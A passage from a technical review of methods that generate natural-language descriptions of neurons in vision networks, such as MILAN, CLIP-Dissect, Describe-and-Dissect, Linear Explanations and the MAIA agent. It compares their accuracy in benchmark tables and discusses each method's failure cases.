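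Oddly, MILAN also agrees with the annotators better than they agree with each other. On the ImageNet version of ResNet-152, for example, it scores 0.35 and they score 0.21. Part of the reason may be that its wording is plainer than theirs, even with the subtraction. Across the paper's generalisation tests, MILAN's descriptions average 2.7 words and use about 1,000 different words, while people's average 4.5 words and use 4,600. Plain wording may help MILAN for the same reason that "depictions" did so well in Bai and colleagues' test.

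The researchers also made the training and test neurons differ in more systematic ways.

| Trained on | Tested on | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of one network's annotated neurons | The other 10% | 0.28 to 0.52 |
| AlexNet | ResNet-152 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-152 | AlexNet | 0.35 |
| Convolutional networks | DINO | 0.34 |
| ImageNet networks | Places365 networks | 0.30 |
| Places365 networks | ImageNet networks | 0.33 |
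| Classifiers | BigGAN | 0.34 |
| BigGAN | Classifiers | 0.27 |

Comparing the two tables gives the best evidence that MILAN transfers. For three of the four networks in the first table, training on the six other networks worked about as well as training on most of the network's own neurons, or slightly better. For the fourth, the Places365 version of AlexNet, the score fell from 0.47 to 0.37. However, the training set always included a network closely related to the held-out one, such as the same architecture trained on different pictures.

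The drop can be larger when MILAN has trained on no such related network. BigGAN neurons score about 0.50 when MILAN has trained on other neurons from the same network and 0.34 when it has trained only on classifiers. Classifier neurons fall from an average of about 0.37 to 0.27 when it has trained only on BigGAN. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that transfer from classifiers to the generator works better than the reverse, but BigGAN neurons lose more from their within-network score than classifier neurons do. Their higher score after transfer may simply mean that they are easier to describe.

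Hernandez and colleagues call all of this a sanity check and put more weight on whether people can use the descriptions for tasks such as finding neurons that respond to faces.

### Noodle dishes

Some of MILAN's descriptions of unseen neurons are precise. It labelled one neuron "the top boundaries of horizontal objects" and another "splashes of water". The two older methods had no clear equivalents in their vocabularies.

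MILAN also describes some neurons badly. One AlexNet neuron fires on what an annotator called "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects", but MILAN described it as "noodle dishes", apparently because of the brass instruments. It described a BigGAN neuron for "sea life" as "similar color patterns". Hernandez and colleagues say MILAN produces wrong or vague descriptions like these because its training annotations lacked the relevant visual concepts.

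In other cases MILAN describes the wrong part of the picture. For a DINO neuron that fires on crowds, it wrote "athletes", who were in the pictures but outside the highlighted regions, possibly because the late layers of the image classifier have already mixed in information from the surroundings by the time MILAN applies the mask. MILAN can also miss half of what a polysemantic neuron responds to. For a neuron that fires on dog faces and cupcakes, it left out the cupcakes. Sometimes the text generation breaks down. One description, "Sewer cover, text on a sign, text on a sign, text on", stops at the captioner's limit of 15 words and punctuation marks.

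### Newer components, same annotations

Bai and colleagues, who built a competing method, argue that MILAN's small training set makes it "more brittle" and often inaccurate far from its training data. Like Oikarinen and Weng, they also consider MILAN hard to upgrade. Kopf and colleagues write that the need for a curated dataset limits MILAN on tasks beyond that dataset. Hernandez and colleagues had themselves warned that the captioner might behave unexpectedly far outside its training domain.

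The noodle dishes support the complaint about brittleness, but the complaint about upgrades is weaker, because the annotations are public and anyone can train a newer model on them. *DeViL* (Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues, 2023) did this using OPT-125M, a small pretrained language model whose weights stay fixed. DeViL trains only a translation network, which converts image features into a sequence of vectors that the language model continues as if they were the start of a text. It therefore starts with all the English that OPT-125M learned in pretraining, whereas MILAN's decoder had to learn to write from the annotations alone.

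They repeated all 13 of MILAN's generalisation tests with DeViL and with ClipCap, a similar design originally made for ordinary captioning. The table shows each method's average BERTScore across the tests.

| Explainer | Within one network (6 tests) | Transfer (7 tests) | All 13 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.417 | 0.316 | 0.362 |
| ClipCap | 0.437 | 0.333 | 0.381 |
| DeViL with ResNet-101 features | 0.443 | 0.333 | 0.384 |
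| DeViL with CLIP features | 0.442 | 0.331 | 0.382 |

So an upgrade was possible without collecting new data, but it raised scores by only about 0.02. Scores on the transfer tests, where brittleness should matter most, improved slightly less than the others. Replacing the ImageNet classifier with CLIP, which was trained on a much wider range of pictures, made no difference. The largest gain, from 0.28 to 0.37, was on the Places365 version of ResNet-152, the network whose annotators agreed with each other least.

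Dani and colleagues argue that small differences in BERTScore can still give a reliable ranking, and on other captioning measures DeViL beats ClipCap more clearly. They don't report those measures for MILAN. Some descriptions improved. For one neuron on which MILAN had failed, DeViL wrote "people and stadiums". With annotations this noisy, better models may have little more to learn from them, or the descriptions may have improved more than the score did.

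Differences of 0.02 are also small compared with the effect that changing experimental settings can have. *MAMI* (Fauzulhaq, Parwitayasa et al., 2024) retrained MILAN's captioner on the annotations for the three Places365 networks, using its own data split and different training settings. On AlexNet, the retrained captioner scored 0.40, compared with 0.47 in the original paper. *MAMI*'s own version combines three attention mechanisms, which decide how much each exemplar counts for the next word. This raised the score on the pooled data from 0.473 to 0.481, but on each separate network one of the single mechanisms did better than the combination. The change did fix some obvious errors. For example, one neuron's label went from "roofs and roofs" to "pizza and roofs", and the human annotation mentions a pizza.

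### Training on ordinary captions after all

DeViL also partly tests the claim that ordinary captions are unsuitable. Dani and colleagues trained the main version on three million captioned pictures from the web, with no neuron annotations. A web caption describes a whole picture, but they wanted DeViL to describe the features at a single position in a single layer. They therefore deleted random positions and entire layers from the input during training, so that the translation network learned to work with partial input.

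The deletions were essential. When DeViL received features from only the last layer, it scored 75.9 with the deletions and 4.7 without them on CIDEr, a standard captioning measure where higher is better. Ordinary captions can therefore teach a model to describe part of a network's internal state, at least for one picture at a time. This version of DeViL doesn't attempt the separate task of finding what 15 regions from different pictures have in common.

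DeViL's output also has the faults that Hernandez and colleagues would have predicted. For one position in a picture of a cat watching television, it produced a sentence beginning "the cat's owner said the cat was sitting on the floor", and another description reads "the most popular motorcycle in the world". Web captions often include context that isn't visible in the picture, and a model trained on them adds such context whether or not the network encodes it. DeViL can also miss things that the network encodes. It described one animal only as a dog, although CLIP, the network under study, gave a 44 per cent probability to the specific breed, American Staffordshire terrier. Dani and colleagues suspect that the breed was too rare in the training captions.

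### Millions of machine-written examples

Recent methods for labelling single units in vision networks often avoid training. *LINE* (2026) describes its method as training-free, and *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) prompts an existing vision-language model to describe SAE features. Researchers have shifted to training explainers for targets larger than single units.

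*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) describes an explainer trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which generates a picture by removing noise in 28 steps. The explainer, a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, receives the generator's activations from partway through this process and answers questions about the picture that will result. Its training set has about 2.5 million questions and answers, roughly 40 times the number of descriptions in MILAN's. A vision-language model wrote them from the prompts and finished pictures, which removes the bottleneck of human annotation, but any mistakes that model makes end up in the training data.

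At each of the three steps the researchers tested, the explainer answered more accurately than a larger vision-language model that looked at the half-finished picture. The explainer's accuracy fell sharply when they shuffled the activations between questions, so it was using the activations and not guessing from the question.

They also checked whether the explainer could identify which parts of the generator matter for a given attribute, such as whether a picture looks like an oil painting or a watercolour. They used it to rank 1,375 components, then replaced the outputs of the top four with those from a picture that had the other attribute. This changed the attribute in 56 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for components ranked with the help of the vision-language model and 8 per cent for randomly chosen ones. MILAN's own tests compare one text with another and provide no evidence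 of this kind.

However, the explainer describes the state of a whole layer as the generator makes one picture, not what any single neuron responds to across many pictures. Yamamoto and colleagues had to train a separate explainer for each of the three steps. Because training took so much compute, they tried only one generator and one random seed. A language model judged all the answers, with no human check.

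## The case for using general-purpose models unchanged

Hernandez and colleagues attributed MILAN's worst descriptions, such as "noodle dishes", to gaps in its training annotations. General-purpose models have far fewer such gaps. CLIP can learn from a practically unlimited supply of captioned pictures, and captioning models, image generators and chat models also learned from very large collections. A project that pays three people to describe each neuron can't cover nearly as wide a range.

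Users can also switch to a better general-purpose model as soon as one is released, whereas upgrading MILAN's captioner still means training it on the same 60,000 descriptions.

CLIP compares one picture with one text, and an ordinary captioner describes one picture. Training-free methods therefore have to split the task of finding what makes a neuron fire into tasks that existing models can do.

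### Choosing the best word from a list

CLIP-Dissect only ever asks CLIP how well a text matches a picture, but it asks this for every picture in the probing dataset and every word in the concept set. CLIP turns picture i into a vector I_i and word j into a vector T_j, and the method stores their inner product in a large table:

P_ij = I_i · T_j

With 50,000 pictures and 20,000 words, the table has a billion entries, but CLIP processes each picture and each word only once. The same table works for every neuron.

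Next, the method runs the pictures through the target network and records the neuron's activation on each one, averaged over the grid. This gives a list with one number per picture, like each word's column in the table. The method returns the word whose column best matches the neuron's list.

Oikarinen and Weng got their best results with a similarity measure called SoftWPMI. Like MILAN's score, it rewards a good match with the exemplars and penalises words that would match anything, but it calculates both parts from CLIP's table.

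The first step is to turn the scores in each row into probabilities, as if CLIP were answering a multiple-choice question with the whole word list as options. Write p(t | x) for the probability of word t on picture x. If B is the set of pictures that show what the neuron responds to, the probability that t applies to all of them is the product

p(t | B) = Π p(t | x_i), over all x_i in B

But nobody knows exactly which pictures belong in B. A neuron's sixtieth-strongest picture may or may not still show the right thing, and the best cut-off probably differs from neuron to neuron. SoftWPMI therefore gives each picture a probability m_i of belonging. If the picture belongs, it contributes the factor p(t | x_i). If it doesn't, it contributes a factor of 1, which leaves the product unchanged. The expected factor is

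m_i p(t | x_i) + (1 − m_i) = 1 + m_i (p(t | x_i) − 1)

If the pictures belong or don't belong independently of each other, the expected product is the product of these factors. Here is an example with three pictures:

| Picture | Probability of belonging | Probability of the word | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Third | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |

The product is 0.48, which matches the average over the two possible sets. Half the time the second picture belongs and the product is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and half the time it doesn't and the product is 0.8. The third picture makes no difference, however badly the word fits it.

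SoftWPMI takes the logarithm of this number, here −0.73, and subtracts the logarithm of the word's average score across all the neurons in the layer. A word like "photo" would fit many neurons' exemplars fairly well, so its high average would lower its final score a lot. A neuron's description therefore depends partly on which other neurons are in its layer.

In practice the set is only slightly soft. The probability of belonging falls from 0.998 for the strongest picture to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for the rest. This mainly limits how much a single picture can lower the product. If CLIP gives the right word a probability near zero on the hundredth picture, a hard cut-off would multiply the product by nearly zero, but the soft set multiplies it by at least 0.03.

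Oikarinen and Weng compared four measures on the output neurons of an image classifier, using the 1,000 class names as the concept set. The table shows how often each measure gave exactly the right name.

| Measure | CIFAR-100 pictures | ImageNet pictures | Average over four probing datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 8.5% | 15.9% | 10.4% |
| Rank reordering | 36.3% | 89.8% | 68.4% |
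| WPMI (hard cut-off) | 23.8% | 87.0% | 61.2% |
| SoftWPMI | 46.2% | 95.0% | 76.8% |

Rank reordering checks whether the neuron's activations and the word's CLIP scores rank the pictures in the same order. Cosine similarity does very badly, probably because it gives too much weight to pictures on which the neuron hardly fires. It came second in the later evaluation by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, but that evaluation compared activations with labels between 0 and 1. Raw CLIP scores are a poor substitute for labels, because a picture without a dog typically scores not much lower for "dog" than a picture with one.

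The 95 per cent figure comes from a multiple-choice test that includes the right answer. On the mpnet measure, the average similarity between the chosen word and the class name was 0.97 with the list of class names, 0.53 with the default list of 20,000 common words, which often lacks the exact class name, and 0.42 with a list of 3,000 words. So although nobody has to label any pictures, the choice of list has a large effect on the result.

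### Herons without birds

Using images from CIFAR-100, one of the four probing datasets, CLIP-Dissect found the right species for 22 of 59 output neurons that detect birds and the right breed for 46 of 118 that detect dogs, even though the dataset contains no pictures of either animal. It identified the neurons for the little blue heron and the great white heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs.

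This is possible because the method compares how the neuron's responses and CLIP's scores vary across the pictures. Even when no picture shows a heron, a heron neuron still responds more to some pictures than to others, and CLIP's scores for "heron" may be higher for the same ones. Network Dissection couldn't do this, because a concept with no labelled pixels always has an intersection over union of zero. MILAN would be very unlikely to, because it describes what the exemplars show.

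The result is good evidence that CLIP's broad training can make up for a poor probing dataset. But a reader who checked the label "little blue heron" against those exemplars would see dolphins and dinosaurs, and would probably reject the label even though it is correct. A hidden neuron has no class name to check the label against.

CLIP-Dissect gives every description a similarity score, which is a rough guide to whether the description can be trusted. Oikarinen and Weng had evaluators rate, from 0 to 1, how well descriptions matched the ten pictures that activated each neuron most strongly. Descriptions with a similarity above 0.16 averaged 0.75, and the rest averaged 0.53. By that cut-off, about 70 per cent of the neurons in one network and 78 per cent in another had a usable description.

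The words CLIP-Dissect assigns are often too general. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applied CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection to 100 resampled versions of the data and found that CLIP-Dissect tended to give more abstract concepts, though it sometimes found concepts that Network Dissection missed. A single word also can't express a combination of concepts. Oikarinen and Weng tried joining pairs of words from each neuron's 100 best matches, which gave some promising descriptions but was slow and inconsistent.

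### Writing descriptions and testing them on new pictures

Describe-and-Dissect uses BLIP to caption the exemplars, GPT-3.5 Turbo to summarise the captions, and Stable Diffusion to generate the test images.

BLIP captions a whole picture and has no information about where in it the neuron fired. The method therefore starts by finding the threshold that best separates the high values in the activation grid from the low ones. It draws boxes around the high regions and adds the cropped regions to the probing dataset. The exemplars are the pictures, cropped or whole, that activate the neuron most strongly.

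Bai and colleagues keep whole pictures alongside the crops because crops can lose the context. For one early neuron, the crops led only to "blue" and the whole pictures led to "aquatic", which they count as an improvement. That is debatable. For a different early neuron, Oikarinen and Weng count CLIP-Dissect's "underwater" as a mistake, because the neuron was probably just responding to blue.

GPT-3.5 first shortens the captions, then writes a label of one to five words that covers most of them. The prompt includes two worked examples. In one, captions about a red tractor, a red ottoman, a red dress, a red car and a red spool of cable become "red-themed scenes". The method collects five candidate descriptions this way.

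Stable Diffusion then generates ten pictures for each of the five candidates, and the method ranks all 50 by how strongly they activate the neuron. Each candidate's score is the average of the squared ranks of its five highest-ranked pictures, so lower is better. Suppose the pictures for "festive decorations" come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 5th and 6th, and those for "colourful objects" come 4th, 7th, 8th, 9th and 10th. Their averages are 15 and 62. The candidate with the lowest average gets 4 points, the next gets 3, and so on down to 0. The method then multiplies these points by how closely the candidate's generated pictures resemble the real exemplars, according to CLIP. The runner-up can beat the first-placed candidate only if its resemblance score is more than a third higher.

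This rule is more elaborate than necessary. When volunteers rated descriptions from 1 to 5, those produced with the full rule averaged 3.93, and those produced with a plain average of the ranks averaged 3.95.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the main steps of their pipeline improve the descriptions. To test the captions, they replaced BLIP with CLIP, which picked the best of 20,000 words for each exemplar, and left the other steps unchanged. On output neurons, similarity to the class name barely changed, falling from 0.459 to 0.447 under mpnet and from 0.760 to 0.758 under CLIP's text embedding. They argue that full captions matter more in the middle layers, and show examples where single words gave GPT-3.5 too little information, but they don't measure the difference there. Output neurons are a weak test of captioning because most class names are short nouns that a word list can come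 close to.

For the selection step, they compared the final description with the first candidate on 200 hidden neurons, using two human ratings per neuron.

| Layer | First candidate | Selected candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.54 | 3.54 |
| 2 | 3.77 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 4.24 |
| 4 | 4.02 | 4.13 |
| All | 3.84 | 3.97 |

The selection step yields a modest gain, but the ratings may understate it if the raters saw only the strongest exemplars, as in the main study. Ratings based on those exemplars measure recall, while the selection step mainly tests precision. In one case, selection replaced the vague description "visual elements" with "colorful festive settings".

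Other training-free methods give the models more evidence. *LINE* repeats the cycle of proposing and testing, and gives the language model the activations from earlier attempts. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), a vision-language model receives the nine pictures that activate a neuron most strongly, each paired with a contrasting picture, and returns three labels of at most four words. Contrasting pictures could help with the problem MILAN left open, since they can show that a neuron doesn't fire on grass alone.

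### Describing more than the strongest activations

CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect both rely on the images that activate a neuron most strongly. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much this leaves out. They set one neuron at a time to zero in the image classifier ResNet-50 and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images.

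| Pictures, from the strongest activation down | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 (as in MILAN) | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (as in CLIP-Dissect) | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

Each of the top 15 pictures matters about nine times as much as an average one, but there are so few that together they account for very little.

Linear Explanations therefore tries to predict the neuron's activation on every picture, as a weighted sum of concepts:

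s(x) = w₁ P(c₁ | x) + w₂ P(c₂ | x) + …

Here P(c | x) is the probability that picture x shows concept c. It can come from human labels or from SigLIP, which was trained to treat each match between a picture and a text as a separate yes-or-no question. CLIP-Dissect's multiple-choice probabilities would be unsuitable because raising the probability of one concept lowers that of others, and a picture can show both a dog and snow.

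SigLIP's own weights stay as they are, but the method fits two other sets of numbers. The first consists of two calibration constants, a and b:

P(c | x) = σ(a · (T_c · I_x) + a · b)

T_c and I_x are SigLIP's vectors for the concept and the picture, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers choose a and b once, to make the probabilities match ImageNet's labels as closely as possible, and reuse them for every neuron and network.

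The second set consists of the weights w for each neuron. A regression first finds weights that predict the activations closely, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. A search then builds the final description one concept at a time. At each step it tries the ten concepts with the largest remaining weights, refits the sum with each one added, and keeps the concept that raises the correlation most. It stops at ten concepts, or when the next one would raise the correlation by less than 0.02. The search mainly helps by shortening descriptions of simple neurons, since it can stop after one concept. For ResNet-50, taking the five concepts with the largest weights gave the same average correlation as the search, 0.377.

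Neuron 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 activates most strongly on snow and skiing, and more weakly on dog-like animals. The other methods miss the weaker activations. A description based on the top exemplars, for example, would mention only the snow. A weighted sum of concepts can cover both. With invented weights, such a description might be 2.0 × "ski slope" + 0.6 × "dog". The predicted activation would then be 1.83 for a picture that is 90 per cent likely to show a ski slope and 5 per cent likely to show a dog, and 0.61 for one with probabilities of 2 and 95 per cent.

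However, a sum can't express the condition that two concepts must appear together. The dogs-in-snow neuron from earlier doesn't fire on dogs indoors or on empty snowy slopes, but any sum with positive weights for "dog" and "snow" predicts some activation for either kind of image. The description would be right only if the concept set contained "dogs in snow".

Even with about five concepts per neuron, the predictions are far from complete. Their correlation with the real activations was 0.377. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones inside the network, the score was 0.07, on a scale where 0 is no better than always using the neuron's average and 1 is perfect. They think better models would help, but suspect that much of the problem is that many neurons have no simple explanation.

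### An agent that designs its own experiments

All of these methods run the same steps for every neuron. A person studying a neuron would instead look at the exemplars, form a guess, and choose the next test based on that guess. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, a system that works this way. It uses GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model at the time, with its weights unchanged.

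GPT-4V receives a description of the available tools and a task, such as describing one neuron. It writes a short Python program, the system runs it, and GPT-4V uses the results to write another program or give its answer. The programs can fetch the 15 ImageNet pictures that activate the neuron most strongly, generate new pictures with Stable Diffusion, edit existing ones, and measure the neuron's activation on any of them. For a neuron that seems to respond to bow ties, MAIA can compare a bow tie on a pet with one on a child. In another experiment, it added antelope horns to a picture of a horse.

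The ability to edit pictures is an important advantage. If every exemplar shows a man in a suit and a bow tie, summarizing the exemplars can't reveal which of these the neuron's activation depends on. Replacing only the bow tie can show whether it matters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) write in their lecture notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that iterative and causal experiments let MAIA find explanations that might otherwise have been missed.

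Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA with some of its tools removed. It did worse with only real exemplars or only generated pictures than with both.

The researchers also tried MAIA on a practical problem. They took a classifier trained on pictures of four dog breeds, where each breed usually appeared against one kind of background, and tested it on pictures with the backgrounds changed. They picked the 50 most informative neurons from its last layer and had MAIA find those that responded to a breed whatever the background. They then refitted the final step of the classifier using only those neurons and the original, misleading training pictures.

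| Neurons used | Accuracy with changed backgrounds |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 73.1% |
| The 50 most informative | 77.9% |
| 22 of the 50, chosen at random | 70.5% |
| 23 chosen with MILAN | 78.6% |
| 23 chosen with GPT-4V in MILAN's place | 69.0% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | 83.7% |

The fifth row counts against the simplest version of the case for general models. GPT-4V did no better than chance, and worse than the small trained captioner, when it worked from fixed exemplars. It did best when it could run experiments. The test covered only one classifier and one dataset, but in it the advantage came from the experiments, and a bigger model alone did not help.

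### Swapping in newer models

Several of these papers tested the claim that better general models bring better descriptions.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| CLIP to SigLIP, in Linear Explanations | Correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 Turbo, in Describe-and-Dissect | Similarity to class names (mpnet) rose from 0.14 to 0.45 |
| BLIP to BLIP-2, in Describe-and-Dissect | Mostly similar descriptions, some worse in early layers |
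| BLIP and GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o alone, in Describe-and-Dissect | Often similar, sometimes worse |
| Stable Diffusion to DALL-E 3, in MAIA | More accurate descriptions |

The biggest improvement in the table is less impressive than it looks, because Bai and colleagues measured it on only 26 output neurons, on which the original pipeline did unusually badly. It scored 0.14 on them, whereas the same pipeline with GPT-3.5 had scored 0.46 on all 1,000 output neurons. GPT-4 Turbo raised the sample's score to about that level, which doesn't show that it would improve the score on the full set.

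The SigLIP result has a different weakness. The simulator that scored the descriptions was another SigLIP model, and Oikarinen and Weng found that a related simulator raises the score. When they used a CLIP model as the simulator, the SigLIP version's correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.30, although it still beat the other methods.

Upgrading to a newer captioning model is easy, but each upgrade needs testing. BLIP-2, for example, missed some simple features in early layers that the older BLIP had captured. Developers improve captioning models to describe scenes better, but a neuron in an early layer may need a caption about texture or colour.

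Later researchers have reused parts of MAIA with other models. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) builds on MAIA's tools and can use Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4V. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a shortened version of the MAIA prompt with vision-language models that run locally, and prompts them for a conclusion after 25 rounds. In 2024, though, Rott Shaham and colleagues had found that freely available models lagged well behind GPT-4V in this role. Their first experiments suggested that fine-tuning might help these models, which would have made MAIA a trained explainer too.

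### Where general models fall short

CLIP-Dissect works only on pictures and concepts that CLIP handles well. Oikarinen and Weng give astronomical images as a case where it may fail. One solution is to replace CLIP with a specialist model. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025), for example, uses a vision-language model made for breast X-rays. Nobody has to annotate neurons for this, but someone must first have trained a suitable model on pictures and text from the field.

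Descriptions can be odd when a network processes unfamiliar kinds of images, such as satellite images. Bai and colleagues applied Describe-and-Dissect to a land-cover classifier, and it described 42 per cent of the neurons in one layer as "fishing". Removing all of them did not change the accuracy on any class, whereas removing the 30 per cent described as pink or purple cut the average accuracy from 95 to 24 per cent. Bai and colleagues conclude that the fishing neurons are irrelevant to the task. These neurons may instead hardly ever fire. The standard pipeline would still describe them, because it gives every neuron a description, but their exemplars would be close to arbitrary and "fishing" would describe nothing in the network.

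Methods that score whole pictures also discard information about where in the picture the neuron fired. CLIP-Dissect returned "zebra" for a neuron that probably detects stripes, and it missed one that fires on white backgrounds. The explainer in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) described a neuron as responding to "things related to indoor settings or rooms" when given the original pictures. When the researchers adjusted the pictures to reflect the activations, the description became "things related to lamps", which fitted the neuron better. Linear Explanations also works with whole pictures, and its correlation on ResNet-50 drops from 0.38 in the last block to 0.23 in the first.

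Describe-and-Dissect uses crops to recover the location, but GPT-3.5 receives only BLIP's captions and cannot recover what they omit. Captions rarely mention contrast or position in the picture. For one neuron that seemed to respond to animal ears, the description left out the ears and wrongly added that the animals were resting. MILAN's captioner avoids this loss of information because it works directly from the image features inside the highlighted region.

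In MAIA, a faulty tool can spoil an experiment. If MAIA asks for a flagpole without a flag, Stable Diffusion may draw the flag anyway, and a high activation would then seem to show that the neuron responds even without a flag. Rott Shaham and colleagues told MAIA to ask for replacements, such as a plain shirt instead of a bow tie, because the editing tool often failed to remove things. They also found that MAIA sometimes drew conclusions from too few pictures or favoured its first guess. To limit this, MAIA can have a fresh copy of GPT-4V, with no knowledge of the earlier experiments, describe the results. The researchers still recommend that a person supervise the process.

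Better models would fix many of these faults, but some features may be hard to put into words. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) used Gemini 3.0 Pro to describe real neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys, from the 15 pictures that activated each neuron most and the 15 that activated it least. Pictures generated from the descriptions drove over 96 per cent of the neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, compared with 10 per cent for random pictures. No annotation project had covered monkey neurons, so this result strongly supports using general models. Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron were less reliable. They worked for 98 per cent of neurons in V4, a later visual area, but for only 56 per cent in V1, where neurons respond to simpler features such as edges. This may be because language has no good words for what suppresses V1 neurons.

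## Vision networks: which descriptions are more accurate

MILAN has scored below the leading training-free methods in nearly every direct comparison on vision networks. Which of those methods scores highest depends mostly on whether the test uses all of a neuron's activations or only the strongest.

### Output neurons

Oikarinen and Weng tested methods on the 1,000 output neurons of ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, as did Bai and colleagues. Both groups measured how close each description came to the class name, with a perfect match scoring 1. They report identical scores for MILAN, so their results can go in one table.

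| Method | Where its words come from | CLIP text embedding | mpnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | Writes its own | 0.708 | 0.279 |
| Network Dissection | Broden's labels | 0.693 | 0.295 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Broden's labels | 0.739 | 0.420 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Writes its own | 0.760 | 0.459 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 20,000 common words | 0.790 | 0.526 |
| CLIP-Dissect | The 1,000 class names | 0.990 | 0.975 |

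The last row shows how unfair this test becomes when the concept set contains the answers. A method that described the "sea lion" neuron as "seals on a beach" would lose points for its wording, while a method that picks from the class names can't lose points that way.

The default list of 20,000 words gives CLIP-Dissect a weaker version of the same advantage, because it contains some of the class names and because a single common noun looks more like a class name than a written phrase does. With this list, CLIP-Dissect beats Describe-and-Dissect by 0.07 on the mpnet measure, but we can't tell from this test how much of that lead comes from the list.

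The list doesn't fully explain MILAN's lower score, though. Broden largely lacks ImageNet's class names, yet CLIP-Dissect scored 0.42 with Broden's labels, against MILAN's 0.28. MILAN's vagueness is a more likely cause. It learned from human descriptions such as "long, thin objects", whereas 118 of the output neurons each detect one breed of dog. An output neuron also gives one number per picture instead of a grid, so MILAN's mask has no region to pick out.

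Two methods can be compared fairly when they choose descriptions from the same list. Oikarinen and Weng compared CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection this way on a scene classifier, using the 267 output neurons whose class names appear in Broden. CLIP-Dissect gave exactly the right name for 58 per cent of them and Network Dissection for 44 per cent, although only Network Dissection used the human pixel labels.

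### Ratings of the strongest images

For hidden neurons, Bai and colleagues used the crowd ratings of top exemplars described earlier. They tested 200 random neurons from each of four layers of ResNet-50 and 50 from each of four layers of ResNet-18, a smaller network trained on scenes.

| Method | Mean rating (1 to 5), ResNet-50 | Chosen as best, ResNet-50 | Mean rating, ResNet-18 | Chosen as best, ResNet-18 |
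|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.7% | 3.33 | 12.6% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.3% | 3.14 | 13.3% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.1% | 3.52 | 19.4% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 50.9% | 4.14 | 54.7% |

On both networks, workers chose MILAN less often than the 25 per cent expected by chance. Its mean rating of 3.21 is also weaker than it looks. When Oikarinen and Weng ran a similar study of CLIP-Dissect, workers gave randomly chosen words an average of 2.61.

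The set-up probably helped Describe-and-Dissect against MILAN. The ten pictures that workers saw for each neuron came from Describe-and-Dissect's own probing dataset, and it had generated its descriptions from much the same pictures. Workers also judged whether a description fitted the pictures, whereas MILAN describes only the regions where the neuron fired. These choices explain less of the lead over CLIP-Dissect, which ranks pictures in the same way. Describe-and-Dissect's phrases seem to fit the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly better than CLIP-Dissect's single words do, but ratings like these measure only recall.

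MILAN did about as well as Describe-and-Dissect on similarity to MILAN's own human annotations. It scored 0.139 against 0.109 on mpnet and was less than 0.01 behind on the other two measures. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because giving every neuron the description "depictions" scored higher than both methods.

### All activations

*Beyond Top Activations* scored descriptions by correlation across the whole range of activations. Its human study was limited to five methods, so the researchers first screened a larger group automatically, using SigLIP to score how well each description fitted each picture. Each method could give only one description or concept per neuron. The neurons came from the last block of ResNet-50 and of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer (which processes a picture as a sequence of patches).

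One of the methods, INVERT, needs no training but does need labelled pictures. It picks the class or broader category whose pictures the neuron best separates from all other pictures. Linear Explanations appears in two versions, one that gets its concept labels from SigLIP and one that uses ImageNet's human class labels.

| Method | Correlation, ResNet-50 | Correlation, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations (SigLIP) | 0.241 | 0.297 |
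| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.185 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.134 |
| Linear Explanations (class labels) | 0.179 | 0.270 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.105 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.150 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.034 |
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.019 |

MILAN came last on both networks, and the researchers left both it and Network Dissection out of the human study. Crowd workers judged the remaining methods on 100 neurons from each network. The table gives the published results both with the same prior for every picture and with SigLIP's prior.

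| Method | ResNet-50, same prior | ViT-B/16, same prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations (SigLIP) | 0.126 | 0.102 | 0.180 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.093 | 0.136 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.064 | 0.147 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.069 | 0.118 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.056 | 0.099 | 0.126 |

Describe-and-Dissect no longer has a large lead over CLIP-Dissect when every picture has the same prior. The two are level on ResNet-50, and CLIP-Dissect is ahead in the other three columns. The standard errors range from about 0.01 to 0.02, so some of these gaps could be due to chance. The results suggest that Describe-and-Dissect is no better than CLIP-Dissect on this measure, but they don't clearly show that it is worse.

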